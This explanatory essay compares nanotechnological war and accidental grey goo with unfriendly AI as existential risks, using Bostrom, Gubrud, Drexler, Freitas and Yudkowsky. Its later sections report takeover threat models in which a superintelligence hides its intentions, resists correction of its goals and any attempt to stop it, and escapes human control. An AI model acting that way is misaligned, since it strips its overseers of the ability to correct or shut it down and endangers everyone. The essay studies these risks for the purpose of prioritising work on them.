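# Nanotechnological war and other non-AI catastrophes compared with unfriendly AI

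## What is being compared, and how risks are ranked

Nanotechnological war and unfriendly AI are two ways humanity might end, and both depend on technology more advanced than anything in use today. Nanotechnological war would use weapons made by molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology for building products by placing molecules precisely. Unfriendly AI is AI, usually imagined as far more capable than humans, that would destroy what humans value in pursuing its goals. Since about 2000, a small literature has compared these two risks with each other and with nuclear war and engineered disease, because people who want to protect the long-term future have to choose what to work on. They need to know which danger most deserves additional effort, and whether the answer would change if advanced AI were guaranteed to be friendly, with goals that reliably preserve what humans value.

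The choice among risks matters mainly because attention is scarce. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from an early popular book on nanotechnology, warned that people can spare so little concern for long-term problems that they must not waste it on trivial or illusory ones.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he measured a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would hurt each of them) and its probability. He called a risk terminal if it would kill its targets or cripple them for good, and endurable if they could recover or find ways to cope. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning it threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. One example is the impact of an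 asteroid 10 to 15 km across, like the one that struck Yucatán 65 million years ago. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, from which humanity might still recover. A world war with conventional weapons would fit, and Bostrom used it as an example of a disaster that is not existential.

Whether a catastrophe is existential depends on whether humanity could recover, which is hard to predict. Bostrom did not class a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as existential. He did include an all-out war between the United States and Russia, partly because survivors might never rebuild an industrial civilisation after earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. A world government that stopped all progress and that nobody could ever overthrow would also count as existential, even if nobody died.

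Bostrom pointed out that nobody can learn to manage such risks by trial and error, so any estimate has to rest on judgement. He therefore treats a risk as real as long as people have grounds to give it some probability. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was impossible, but they did not know that at the start, so Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk at the time. The same rule applies to molecular manufacturing. It may turn out to be impossible, and that doubt lowers the probability of the danger but does not remove it from the list of risks.

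### Molecular manufacturing

Ordinary factories cast, cut and mix enormous numbers of atoms at a time, and chemists mostly let molecules meet at random in a solution. A molecular manufacturing system would hold each molecule in position and bond it at the place set by the design. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* offers newcomers the analogy of an automated factory full of conveyor belts, rollers and swinging robot arms, but a million times smaller and working a million times faster.

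The American engineer K. Eric Drexler, who did most to develop the idea, published a design in 1992. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes how it would work. Small organic molecules in solution enter through a mechanism that sorts and orients them. Mill-like machines assemble the molecules into parts, larger manipulators join those into bigger parts, and after ten stages a product weighing about 1 kg and measuring about 20 cm comes out. The cycle would take about an hour.

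A nanofactory is a system of this sort that can make large products, including copies of itself. The copying alarms people because the number of nanofactories could grow very quickly. If each one could build another every day (an invented figure), a single nanofactory would become about a thousand after ten days and about a million after twenty. Nobody has built a nanofactory, and some scientists doubt that anyone can.

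Molecular manufacturing is different from the nanotechnology on sale now. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, noted that people apply the word "nanotechnology" to carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and scanning tunnelling microscopes. It did not count any of these as molecular manufacturing, because none of them lets a user program the construction of large objects. The nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) that the risks of current nanotechnology, such as industrial accidents and the spread of new chemicals, are most likely not catastrophic. In *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, Phoenix and Mike Treder (2008) saw no significant global catastrophic risk in most nanoscale technologies, but thought that molecular manufacturing might pose several.

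### War, release and accident

Nanotechnology could do catastrophic harm in three quite different ways, and writers who rank "nanotechnology" as a single danger often run them together.

One risk from nanotechnology is war between states. Sandberg (2014), in *The five biggest threats to human existence*, imagined governments "printing" large numbers of autonomous weapons and the facilities to make more. He also imagined small, precise weapons, such as a poison that acts like a nerve gas but seeks out its victims. These weapons would not need to replicate to be dangerous, because a government could make them quickly and cheaply. Several writers argue that the resulting arms race would be less stable than the nuclear one.

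A single malicious person with mature nanotechnology could, without a state's help, build and release bacterium-sized machines that feed on organic matter and copy themselves. Bostrom thought such replicators could eat the biosphere, poison it, burn it or block out the sunlight. He also thought they would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against them.

Nanotechnology could also cause a catastrophe by accident. The scenario that made the subject famous is grey goo, in which self-replicating machines spread uncontrolled and consume living matter. In a 1986 passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler described how tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. In 2004 he and Phoenix argued that a factory without free-living replicators would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody has a reason to do the difficult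 engineering that grey goo would require. A press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), announced their paper, and some newspapers took this to mean that nanotechnology was safe. Drexler objected in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004). He wrote that runaway replication breaks no physical law but had become an "obsolete distraction" from the chief danger, which is what people would choose to do with the technology while competing for wealth and military advantage.

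The argument from efficiency works well against accidents but less well against deliberate release, since an attacker may want a replicator for its own sake, however awkward it is to build. Sandberg partly answers this by saying that some maniac might eventually succeed, but there are easier ways to cause destruction. Accidents also remain possible. Bostrom listed precautions that would make them very unlikely, such as sealed environments, or machines that depend on a rare chemical and stop working after any mutation. But he observed that armed forces under pressure may not take these precautions, just as nuclear powers keep arsenals on hair-trigger alert even though civilian reactors show that nuclear technology can be used without such arsenals.

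### Unfriendly AI, friendly AI and the intelligence explosion

The fear of unfriendly AI usually concerns a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, whose makers give it the wrong goals by mistake. Most researchers today call such an AI misaligned. It could be dangerous without hating people. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. It is doing what it was built to do, and nobody can stop it because it is so much more intelligent than people. Sandberg compares this to the position of the other apes, whose survival now depends almost entirely on what humans decide.

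Friendly AI, now mostly called aligned AI, would have the same power as unfriendly AI but goals that reliably preserve what humans value. Sandberg explains that this is hard to arrange because human values are diffuse and complex, people express them badly, and even someone who stated a wish exactly might not foresee all its consequences. An AI that served its owners perfectly could still be unfriendly to everyone else. Bostrom describes a small group that controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals, and permanently imposes the group's own idiosyncratic values on everyone else. The question of what to do once friendly AI is assured therefore depends on whose values the AI would preserve.

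An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability as AI systems improve AI systems. Sandberg wrote in 2014 that software might gain ability faster than a biological mind because it runs faster on faster computers, it can spread over many of them, and programmers can test and update different versions while it runs. If software became good enough at writing better software, each improvement might speed up the next, and one system, or the people directing it, could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Sandberg did not claim to know whether this would happen, and he judged superintelligence the risk on his list most likely to prove either "massive or just a mirage". An explosion could produce friendly AI, and AI with terrible goals could also develop slowly.

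### How to rank the dangers

Sound estimates of each danger's *scale* (how much harm it would do) and *probability* would let us rank dangers by expected harm, but not decide which to work on. Bostrom added that a risk is more serious, other things equal, if human action can make it much more or less probable, a property called *tractability*. Sandberg's example of an intractable danger is a gamma-ray burst, which could do terrible damage and which nobody can do anything about. Tractability also changes with time. People once saw pestilence as an act of God, but sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics made it a failure of public health.

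*Neglectedness* is how little other people already do about a danger. It matters because the first people to work on a problem usually do the easiest useful work. Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. Tractability and neglectedness help determine *marginal impact*, the good done by one more person or dollar. *Comparative advantage* matters too, because a particular person may be much better suited to one problem than to another.

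The largest danger may not be the best one to work on. Suppose a plague has a 10% chance of ending humanity this century, and 10,000 people work on preventing it. An AI accident has a 1% chance, and 50 people work on preventing that. Suppose also that each doubling of the workforce on a danger removes 2% of that danger.

| | Plague | AI accident |
|---|---|---|
| Probability now | 10% | 1% |
| People at work now | 10,000 | 50 |
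| Probability after a doubling | 9.8% | 0.98% |
| Average reduction per new person (percentage points) | 0.00002 | 0.0004 |

The plague is ten times as probable as the AI accident, yet an average newcomer does twenty times as much good by working on the accident. This conclusion depends on the assumption of 2%. If a doubling removed less than 0.1% of the AI problem, working on the plague would do more good. A virologist might also be an exception. If she could do thirty times as much as an average newcomer against the plague, and no more than average against the accident, she should keep working on the plague.

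If friendly AI were assured, a planner could remove the AI accident from the comparison. But the planner would also have to reassess the plague, because a friendly superintelligence might help prevent it or change how the people working on it should spend their time.

### From *Engines of Creation* to *Global Catastrophic Risks*

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* introduced molecular manufacturing to a wide public in 1986. Its appeal was mostly the prospect of cheap abundance and cures for disease. Drexler later explained that he included a worst case because he feared the benefits would lead readers to ignore the risks. He did not expect swarms of self-replicating "nanobugs" to dominate the public's picture of the technology.

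Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had read Drexler's book in the 1980s and felt reassured by it. He then heard from physicists that nanotechnology might not work. In 1999 a colleague told him that molecular electronics had become practical, and he went back to Drexler and found some of the proposed safeguards naive. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and closely guarded information, but he feared that knowledge alone would be enough for these newer technologies, putting mass destruction within reach of small groups. He was afraid of both intelligent machines and nanotechnology, largely for the same reason, and did not ask which posed the greater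 threat.

Two years later, Bostrom ranked such dangers within four classes of existential disaster. In a *bang*, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a sudden disaster. In a *crunch*, human life goes on but can never develop much further. In a *shriek*, development continues but achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, an advanced civilisation gradually loses the things that people value. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology is first among the bangs, followed by nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, engineered disease fifth and accidental grey goo sixth.

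Bostrom tried to rank the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, and he offered the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm assertion. The ranking gives weaker support to the case for nanotechnological war than its first entry, deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, suggests. That entry covers both a lone attacker who releases replicators and an arms race between states, and Bostrom did not say how he divided the probability between them. Flawed superintelligence also appears among the shrieks, so its place among the bangs understates its total weight in his scheme.

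He also did not treat the list as a guide to spending. Asteroid and comet impacts are tenth of the eleven bangs, but he suggested spending more on the programmes that track them because some of the lesser risks are fairly cheap to counter. He had nothing to add to the vast existing literature on nuclear war, which is second on the list.

The standard collection on the subject is *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), which includes essays on AI, nanotechnology, nuclear war, biological weapons and several natural hazards. In its nanotechnology chapter, *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, Phoenix and Treder put the consumption of the biosphere by replicators last among the dangers of molecular manufacturing, after economic disruption, destructive global government and environmental damage. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, a conference abstract from the same year,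 Treder and Phoenix began their list with a fast-moving arms race that leads to global war, and suggested that the dangers might call for international regulation.

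## The case that nanotechnological war is the first danger

Treder and Phoenix put a fast-moving arms race first on their list of dangers, and other writers who fear molecular manufacturing tend to give the same reason. They expect the technology to let states build weapons so quickly that nuclear deterrence would stop working. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland made this argument at length in a late-1990s conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*.

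Gubrud had little interest in exotic weapons. He thought that someone could make a germ that kills only people with certain DNA, but that it would endanger its makers and be useless against an enemy whose machines did the fighting. In his view, killing people is easy, and the hard part of war is destroying a well-armed enemy's forces before they destroy yours. Success therefore depends on how many good weapons each side has and how quickly it can use them.

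He was also writing about war between equals. The United States had beaten Iraq in 1991 with superior numbers and a generation's lead in technology, and he thought planners could learn nothing from that about fighting a country as advanced as their own. He expected the United States, Japan and Europe to race to build assemblers (molecular machines that can build copies of themselves) once these seemed about five years away, and Russia, China, India and Israel to join them. He expected the winner to lead by a few years at most.

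### From fast factories to a first strike

Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, pointed out that a single molecular machine placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make one gram of material. The machines would therefore have to make a great many more machines before they were useful in a war. Gubrud supposed that mature machines might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, and that a country could, in about a day, build as many weapons as its raw materials and energy allowed. Nuclear arsenals grew far more slowly. The world's total peaked at close to 50,000 devices in the mid-1980s, some forty years after the first, and making them took large industrial programmes that other countries could watch.

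This speed would make a small lead more valuable. While both sides' factories are copying themselves, a side that starts one copying cycle late has only about half the other's forces, and Gubrud thought that an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. Strategists call an arms race unstable when a state can gain a significant advantage by surging ahead. The nuclear arms race was fairly stable in this sense, at least in its later decades, because a few hundred deliverable warheads already ruled out any meaningful victory and another thousand changed little. Gubrud noted that both superpowers could have built several times as many warheads as they did. He doubted that states with nanofactories would show the same restraint. If weapons cost almost nothing, a government that keeps its forces small relies on every rival to do the same.

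Nuclear states also knew roughly what they were facing, because they tested their warheads and could count many of each other's missiles. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder (2005) predicted that governments would lose this knowledge. Engineers could design and test a new weapon cheaply, and factories could then produce vast numbers overnight. A government might have no idea how many weapons a lightly armed neighbour would have the following week. The new weapons would also be untested in battle, so both sides could easily misjudge who would win. Treder allowed that this uncertainty might make governments cautious, but thought it could also tempt them to attack before a rival developed or built more weapons.

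Intercontinental missiles shortened warning times at the end of the 1950s. Military planners then had to assume that an attack could destroy their bombers and missiles on the ground with only minutes' notice. Gubrud treats the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as the climax of that change. He expects nanotechnology to shorten warning times again, especially in places that nobody owns. He imagines rival swarms of small machines mingling throughout the oceans and in near-Earth orbit, each within close range of an enemy. An attacker could send out a coded order and then strike everywhere at once. The victim's machines could not warn each other faster than the speed of light, and a strike would take less time as the swarms grew and the gaps between enemies closed.

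Deterrence depends on the victim of a first strike still being able to destroy the attacker, and missile submarines made this close to certain because they were hard to find. Gubrud expects tiny, cheap sensors spread through the sea to make hiding submarines impossible. Machines the size of small insects might also slip into a country in peacetime and disable its weapons on command. A government that discovered them would not know whether they were there to spy or to begin an attack. Its rival could also dig deep shelters for an entire population, perhaps within days, and build almost any number of missile interceptors. The rival's leaders might come to believe they could win a nuclear war.

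By this point a war could start even if neither government wanted one. A country that knew it was weaker might start building in secret and then feel it had to use its lead before losing it. A country that had been dominant for decades might see a competitor catching up and attack while it still could. Strategists call a crisis unstable when whoever moves first gains an advantage in the fighting that follows. Gubrud claims that a confrontation between nanotechnological powers would be unstable in this way, and that the arms race leading up to it would also be unstable.

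Treder gives another reason to expect war. He credits the long peace between great powers partly to trade, and countries that could make most of what they need from local materials and cheap solar power would have less reason to stay on good terms. Gubrud agrees, and adds that the technology would also let countries mine the oceans, Antarctica and space, which could create new disputes even between friendly democracies. This part of the case is weaker than the rest. Extensive trade did not stop the great powers from fighting in 1914, so losing it may matter less than Treder supposes.

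### Thirty doublings

Much depends on how fast nanofactories can copy themselves. Suppose a country has one kilogram of nanofactory and sets it to make more. After 30 doublings it has about a million tonnes, roughly the weight of ten large aircraft carriers. Those factories could then make a million tonnes of weapons in the time it would take them to double once more.

The doubling times in the table are illustrative. Fifteen minutes is Gubrud's guess for mature machines. One day matches the portable appliances Treder describes, which would make their own weight in products every day. One week is for a clumsier early design.

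| Time per doubling | Time to reach a million tonnes | Advantage over a rival that starts five days later | Average power needed for the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 hours | Build-up finished before the rival starts | 56,000 gigawatts |
| 1 day | 30 days | 32 to 1 | 580 gigawatts |
| 1 week | 30 weeks | 1.6 to 1 | 83 gigawatts |

The power figures assume that making a kilogram of product takes about 100 megajoules, three or four times the energy in a kilogram of coal. This is Drexler's estimate for a process that nobody has tried to make efficient. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) uses the same figure. Drexler thought a process using a thousandth as much energy might be possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design for one.

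Energy rules out the fastest build-up. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) put humanity's total energy use in 1998 at 12,000 gigawatts, and the last fifteen-minute doubling would need more than four times that total. Doubling once a day is more plausible, but it would still be hard to power. Phoenix calculated that a square mile of desert receives an average of over 500 megawatts of sunlight, of which a good collector might capture half. The last day of copying would then need around 2,300 square miles of collectors. The factories could make the collectors, but Phoenix thought each one would take a few days to collect as much energy as was used to make it. A country that relied on new collectors could therefore hardly keep doubling every day.

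Raw material is less of an obstacle. Even if the factories were pure carbon, a million tonnes of them would contain at most about a ten-millionth of the carbon in the world's coal. But early factories would probably need purified chemicals, and the plants that make those chemicals would have to grow as well. Rarer elements could also cause delays. Freitas found that machines built to some published designs might take up to 41 times as long to copy themselves if they gathered their own sulphur, because it is so scarce in nature compared with the amount the designs require. A government could avoid this delay by stockpiling sulphur.

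Nearly all the energy ends up as heat, which the factories must get rid of and which other countries might detect. At one doubling a day, the twentieth doubling would use about 0.6 gigawatts, roughly the output of one power station and not hard to disguise. The thirtieth would use the output of hundreds. A rival might therefore have about ten days to notice the build-up, decide what it meant and respond. At one doubling a week, it would have about ten weeks, and a delay of five days would matter much less. The instability argument is strong if factories double in a day or less, and much weaker if they take a week or more. Nobody knows which is more realistic, or whether such factories are possible.

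### Why these writers rank war above accident

Grey goo would also depend on rapid copying, and Robert Freitas tried to calculate how fast that copying could be. He published his paper in April 2000, the same month as Joy's essay, while he was a research scientist at Zyvex, a company that hoped to build assemblers.

Freitas estimated that a minimal replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in about 100 seconds. Living things on Earth weigh about 5 trillion tonnes in total, and a little under a quarter of that is carbon, which the replicators would use to build themselves. If nothing slowed them, the descendants of a single replicator could consume the biosphere in about two hours.

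Replicators carried by the wind from one place would take about a month to spread around the world, but only 40 minutes if they were released at a million evenly spaced sites. Freitas concluded that distance was no protection, but this is true only of a deliberate attack, because an accident would probably begin in one place.

Heat would slow the replicators down. At full speed, they would warm their surroundings until water boiled and their food burned. Freitas calculated that to keep the Earth's average temperature below about 27°C, they would have to start slowing down after converting only 0.001% of the biosphere, and the last 17 or so doublings would take about seven months. If they warmed the Earth by only about 4°C, they would need around 20 months to finish. He thought that people watching for unusual heat would notice them in time to respond, even on the ocean floor, where about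 20,000 tonnes of them would warm the water detectably. He also judged such machines highly unlikely to arise by accident, because a replicator able to digest every kind of living thing would take long and careful design.

Within weeks, Peter McCluskey pointed out in *Re: New paper on Grey Goo problem* (2000) that 20 months is the time needed to convert the whole biosphere, but a replicator can kill something without converting it. It could turn a tenth of the living matter it met into copies of itself and store the rest in a "stomach". Destruction might then spread about ten times as fast, taking two months instead of 20. He also doubted that early detection would be enough, since people often detect wildfires and invasions early and still fail to stop them.

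McCluskey is right that Freitas's figure is not a safe lower limit. But a replicator that kills efficiently and digests later is a weapon that somebody would have to design. His objection therefore makes deliberate attack look more dangerous, but gives no reason to think an accident is more likely.

Phoenix and Drexler further reduced the fear of accidents in June 2004 with *Safe exponential manufacturing*, which argued that efficient factories need no free-living replicators. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* reproduces its abstract. Manufacturing of this kind is still exponential, because a factory that is bolted to the floor and cannot forage can make another factory when its owner tells it to, and the second can make a third. An arms race needs only this rapid doubling, which Phoenix and Drexler had shown how to achieve without grey goo.

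The newspapers that took the paper to mean nanotechnology was safe missed this. Drexler came to regret the catchy name "grey goo" and suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He also wished he had started describing nanofactories sooner as bulky desktop machines with a fan and small rubber feet, because readers might then have worried less about swarms and more about what competing governments would do.

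### Defence, retaliation and arms control

Defenders could use nanofactories too. If an attacker can double its missiles every day, its target can double its interceptors, and the two might cancel out. Gubrud accepts that defences would become much better, but he thinks this could make war more likely, since leaders who feel safe from retaliation have less reason to avoid a fight. He also thinks attackers keep the advantage of surprise where the two sides' forces are mixed together. This is his clearest case, but it mostly concerns the oceans and space, because a country could at least try to keep enemy machines off its own territory and guard its borders, even underground. Gubrud admits that a commander might hope to fight only in the contested zones, but he doubts the war would stay there.

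Nuclear weapons are a more serious problem for his argument. Gubrud expects them to remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology is very refined, partly because radiation may easily damage tiny machines. A country that fell behind could also build more warheads. He estimated that, without any new technology, China or India could have tens of thousands within about a decade, and the United States could have hundreds of thousands. With nanofactories, the totals could reach millions. He concedes that arsenals this large ought to deter anyone from a war that might lead to their use, but replies that leaders may not stay calm when their forward forces could be destroyed in an instant. His argument therefore depends on how people behave in a crisis, which is much harder to predict than how quickly a factory copies itself.

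The reply also matters for the ranking, because most of the instability argument concerns why a war would start. It does not establish that the war would kill everyone or prevent recovery, and without one of those outcomes the war would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Gubrud's millions of warheads are one way it could become existential. He also mentions "doomsday machines" that would make whole regions intensely radioactive. An army might use them to destroy an enemy's nanotechnology, killing everything else in the area. Such an extinction would be partly nuclear, with molecular manufacturing producing the weapons in large numbers. Replicators designed to kill could also cause extinction, but a state that wanted to survive the war would have little use for them.

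Gubrud is pessimistic about deterrence but more hopeful about arms control. He thinks governments could do a lot to control nanotechnological weapons if they really wanted to, and that people forget this when they dismiss a ban as impractical and impossible to verify. For example, inspectors could confirm that a country is not producing huge quantities of arms or preparing factories to do so, if it lets them keep monitoring equipment on its territory. He wants governments to begin with a treaty against weapons in orbit and to settle who owns the resources of the sea and space before anyone can exploit them. He thinks they will eventually need a single international security system. They would have to start early, because a government is likely to expel inspectors once a serious crisis begins.

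The waste heat from a build-up would help these inspectors, but peaceful nanofactories would make their job much harder. If a country already had a million tonnes of factories making houses and solar panels, it would have completed its 30 doublings before the crisis began. It could switch to weapons in a day, with no build-up to detect. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) proposed a partial remedy, which was to allow wide use of nanofactories but have a central authority control what the factories made. Their think tank, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, also favoured a closely guarded international programme to develop the technology early. According to KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003), it feared smuggling because a single small unrestricted factory would be easy to hide and fully dangerous. Central control might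 keep weapons from criminals and small groups, but it would prevent war between states only if rival states agreed to share the controls.

Gubrud also noticed that his argument did not require molecular manufacturing. People limit how fast a country can arm itself, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist fighting senseless wars. If AI could replace them in mines, factories and armies, ordinary machinery could build more machinery, though more slowly than nanofactories would. Someone who accepts the instability argument should therefore worry about automated war production in general, even if nanofactories are impossible. Gubrud thought the worst case was for advanced AI and molecular manufacturing to arrive together.

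### Yudkowsky's forecast of 1999

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, at first hoped that AI would arrive in time to prevent a nanotechnological war. In January 1999, when he was 19, he told an internet mailing list that he expected "a major storm" within 15 years, which pessimists could call the "Horizon Wars". He wrote in *Major Technologies* (1999) that he expected this unless somebody managed a "quick kill" in AI. In a passage quoted in Billy Brown's reply, Yudkowsky called a quick kill humanity's main hope of survival and proposed an open-source project on the scale of Linux.

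Brown volunteered to help, although he was less worried about the weapons that already existed. He thought that a nuclear war would kill a huge number of people and return industry to its pre-Second World War level for a couple of decades, but that humanity would recover. He said that building enough large bombs to kill everyone was feasible, but that nobody had come close to doing it. His reassurance would no longer apply in the arms race that Gubrud describes.

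That March, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999) quotes his message, with which den Otter disagreed. Yudkowsky's most realistic estimate was that "nanowar" would come before 2015 and that a self-improving AI would surpass humans in 2020. At the earliest, the war might come in 2003, while his own AI project, Elisson, might succeed in 2006 if everything went well. The war came first in both estimates, so he wanted to speed up the AI. The 30% was the chance that humanity would survive at all, and he did not say in this passage how much of the remaining 70% or more he attributed to nanotechnology.

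Den Otter concluded that people should build a spacecraft and escape the danger. Gubrud had already dismissed this idea, arguing that anyone who tried to claim territory in space would provoke a war that followed them there.

Yudkowsky's hurry makes more sense given how quickly he expected nanotechnology to develop. That August, in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading* (1999), he predicted that engineers would build virtually everything Drexler had written about within a year of the first assembler, and he was not sure the planet would still be around afterwards. A year would leave almost no time to agree a treaty or develop defences. He had also told Brown that he would not ask for time, despite his age, "because Zyvex won't wait". In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he aimed to finish a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, both before his 2015 deadline.

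No one had built a nanofactory by any of these dates. The failed forecast counts against Yudkowsky's sense of timing more than against Gubrud's argument, which describes what would happen if several states had the technology and does not depend on their getting it by 2015. But the case for rushing AI did depend on timing, because there was no need to hurry to get ahead of nanotechnology if it was not about to arrive.

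The plan also required the AI to be safe. Yudkowsky assured Brown that keeping it sane was mostly a matter of not doing stupid things, but he abandoned this view later, when he came to regard unfriendly AI as the greater danger.

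## The case that unfriendly AI outranks every other risk

In 1999, Yudkowsky planned to build a self-improving AI before anyone could fight a nanotechnological war, and he assumed that the AI would turn out well. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled that he was slow to question this assumption. Even after he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he thought that if people survived long enough to build a smarter mind, it would be too intelligent to go wrong.

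Yudkowsky had noticed the problem by 2001, when he tried in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* to describe the design features that would make an AI benevolent. But he still did not really believe that he could fail. In late 2002 he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, if he had built it, it would have killed him and everyone else.

This also changed his view of racing to build AI. He had argued, as AI developers often do, that if he slowed down to work on safety, a less careful project would overtake him. He now thought that even the most careful project could kill everyone if it was not careful enough. He decided to stop trying to build an AI until he knew how to make one safe.

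One reader, apparently Shane Legg, who helped found the AI company DeepMind two years later, thought this was risky too. He expected anyone who worked on friendliness without a particular AI design in mind to overlook something important, and to finish after somebody else had built a powerful AI. Another reader replied that there is no point in being the first to build an AI that nobody knows to be friendly. This is true, but it does not help if a careless project finishes first.

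### The premises

Yudkowsky (2008) set out much of the case for putting AI first in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He compared AI with other causes more directly in an interview with the mathematician John Baez, which Baez published in 2011. The argument has six premises:

- A superintelligence will have goals that are disastrous for people unless its makers solve a difficult technical problem.
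- It would work against every attempt to stop it.
- It would leave people no refuge and no second attempt.
- Humanity will have to face the problem at some point.
- Hardly anyone is working on it.
- Solving it would help with the other risks.

Someone could accept several of these claims and still put another danger first. For example, if unfriendly AI were terrible but impossible to prepare for, a newcomer might do more good by working on pandemics.

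### Why the goals would be wrong

Yudkowsky thinks the range of possible minds is vast and human minds occupy a tiny part of it, but that people picture AIs as a foreign tribe with a shared character. Most of the other possible minds would not care about people at all. The makers of an AI therefore have to pick one of the rare minds whose goals suit humans, and they may wrongly believe they have succeeded.

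Yudkowsky's example is a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more powerful machines as their basic emotion. Yudkowsky argued that a program trained on smiling faces might respond just as strongly to a tiny picture of a smile. While the AI was weak, it could produce smiles only by doing what people wanted, so it would seem to work. A powerful AI might instead fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that the comparison with simple recognition programs did not apply to his kind of learning in general, and that he had already replaced the proposal with one in which people's agreement helped to correct the machine.

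Getting an AI's goals almost right may not be enough. Yudkowsky asked Baez to imagine aliens who shared every human value except the dislike of boredom. They might repeat a single wonderful experience forever, and most of what people would want from the future would be lost.

An AI also has a reason to keep its goals, whatever they are. Yudkowsky compares this to Gandhi, who does not want people to die and so would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill. An AI whose goal is to make smiley faces would likewise resist an improvement to its goals, since that would lead to fewer smiley faces.

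Some sceptics accept part of this argument. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which premises he rejected, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found some of the other claims too full of jargon to judge. That agreement does not settle whether unfriendly AI outranks other risks, because an AI with bad goals is a minor danger if people can switch it off.

### An opponent cleverer than its makers

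A superintelligence could study each defence and look for a way round it, whereas a nuclear warhead does not respond when someone builds a shelter. It could also hide its intentions until the defenders could no longer stop it. Nanotechnological war involves intelligent opponents too, but both sides are human, so each can hope to understand what the other is doing, and their engineers are about equally clever.

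Yudkowsky gives a physical reason for thinking an AI might be much cleverer than a human. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and send signals at about 150 metres a second, both very slow by the standards of electronics. He thinks it should be physically possible to build a mind that runs a million times faster than a brain and so does a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

He also thinks an AI might reach this level suddenly, and compares its growth with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists added layers of graphite and uranium at a steady rate. Below a certain size the reaction always died out, but once they added the 57th layer it could sustain itself. Similarly, if each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement produces about 1,700 in total before the process stops. If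 the figure is 1.0006, there is no such limit.

The analogy shows how steady work could produce a sudden jump, but not that AI has such a threshold. Yudkowsky said he could not calculate whether it did, though he thought a sharp jump was the most likely outcome.

Some critics doubt that intelligence can grow so far. *What To Do*, a 2011 discussion on the forum Less Wrong, includes a summary of science-fiction writer Greg Egan's views. In his fiction, all minds face the same basic limits on computation, so none can be vastly more capable than the rest. One participant replied that even if Egan were right, AIs could think millions of times faster than people, copy themselves in huge numbers and coordinate far better than any human organisation. Another pointed out that some computing problems appear to have no efficient solution, and that an AI redesigning itself may run into them. Others answered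 that such an AI would rarely need perfect solutions, and that real cases are often easier than the worst ones.

The reply to Egan is partly persuasive. A million copies of a good engineer would be a formidable opponent, even if none of them were a genius. But they would need computers and electricity, which people might be able to cut off. The argument is therefore strongest if the AI can escape human control before anyone realises they need to stop it.

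### No refuge and no second attempt

People could survive many wars and plagues by living somewhere remote or going underground. Yudkowsky thinks neither would protect them from an AI with advanced nanotechnology, because it could rearrange all the matter in the solar system, including their shelters, to suit its goals.

People can also learn from a smaller disaster how to avoid a larger one. After an epidemic kills thousands, governments may prepare for one that could kill billions. Yudkowsky fears that there will be no such warning with AI, because a design can seem safe while it is weak and become lethal once it is stronger than its makers.

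He uses the term *first-mover effect* for the possibility that the first AI past some threshold decides everyone's future. Humans benefited from one. Chimpanzees are close relatives, but humans acquired language and technology a little earlier and took control of the planet. If AI works like this, somebody has to build a friendly AI on the first attempt, before anyone builds an unfriendly one.

But there may be no first-mover effect. If AIs improve gradually and no single one can overpower the rest, friendly AIs might restrain a few dangerous ones. Researchers could copy each other's successes, and governments could penalise companies whose AIs do harm. The danger would then be much more like other technological dangers, and "no second attempt" would be an exaggeration.

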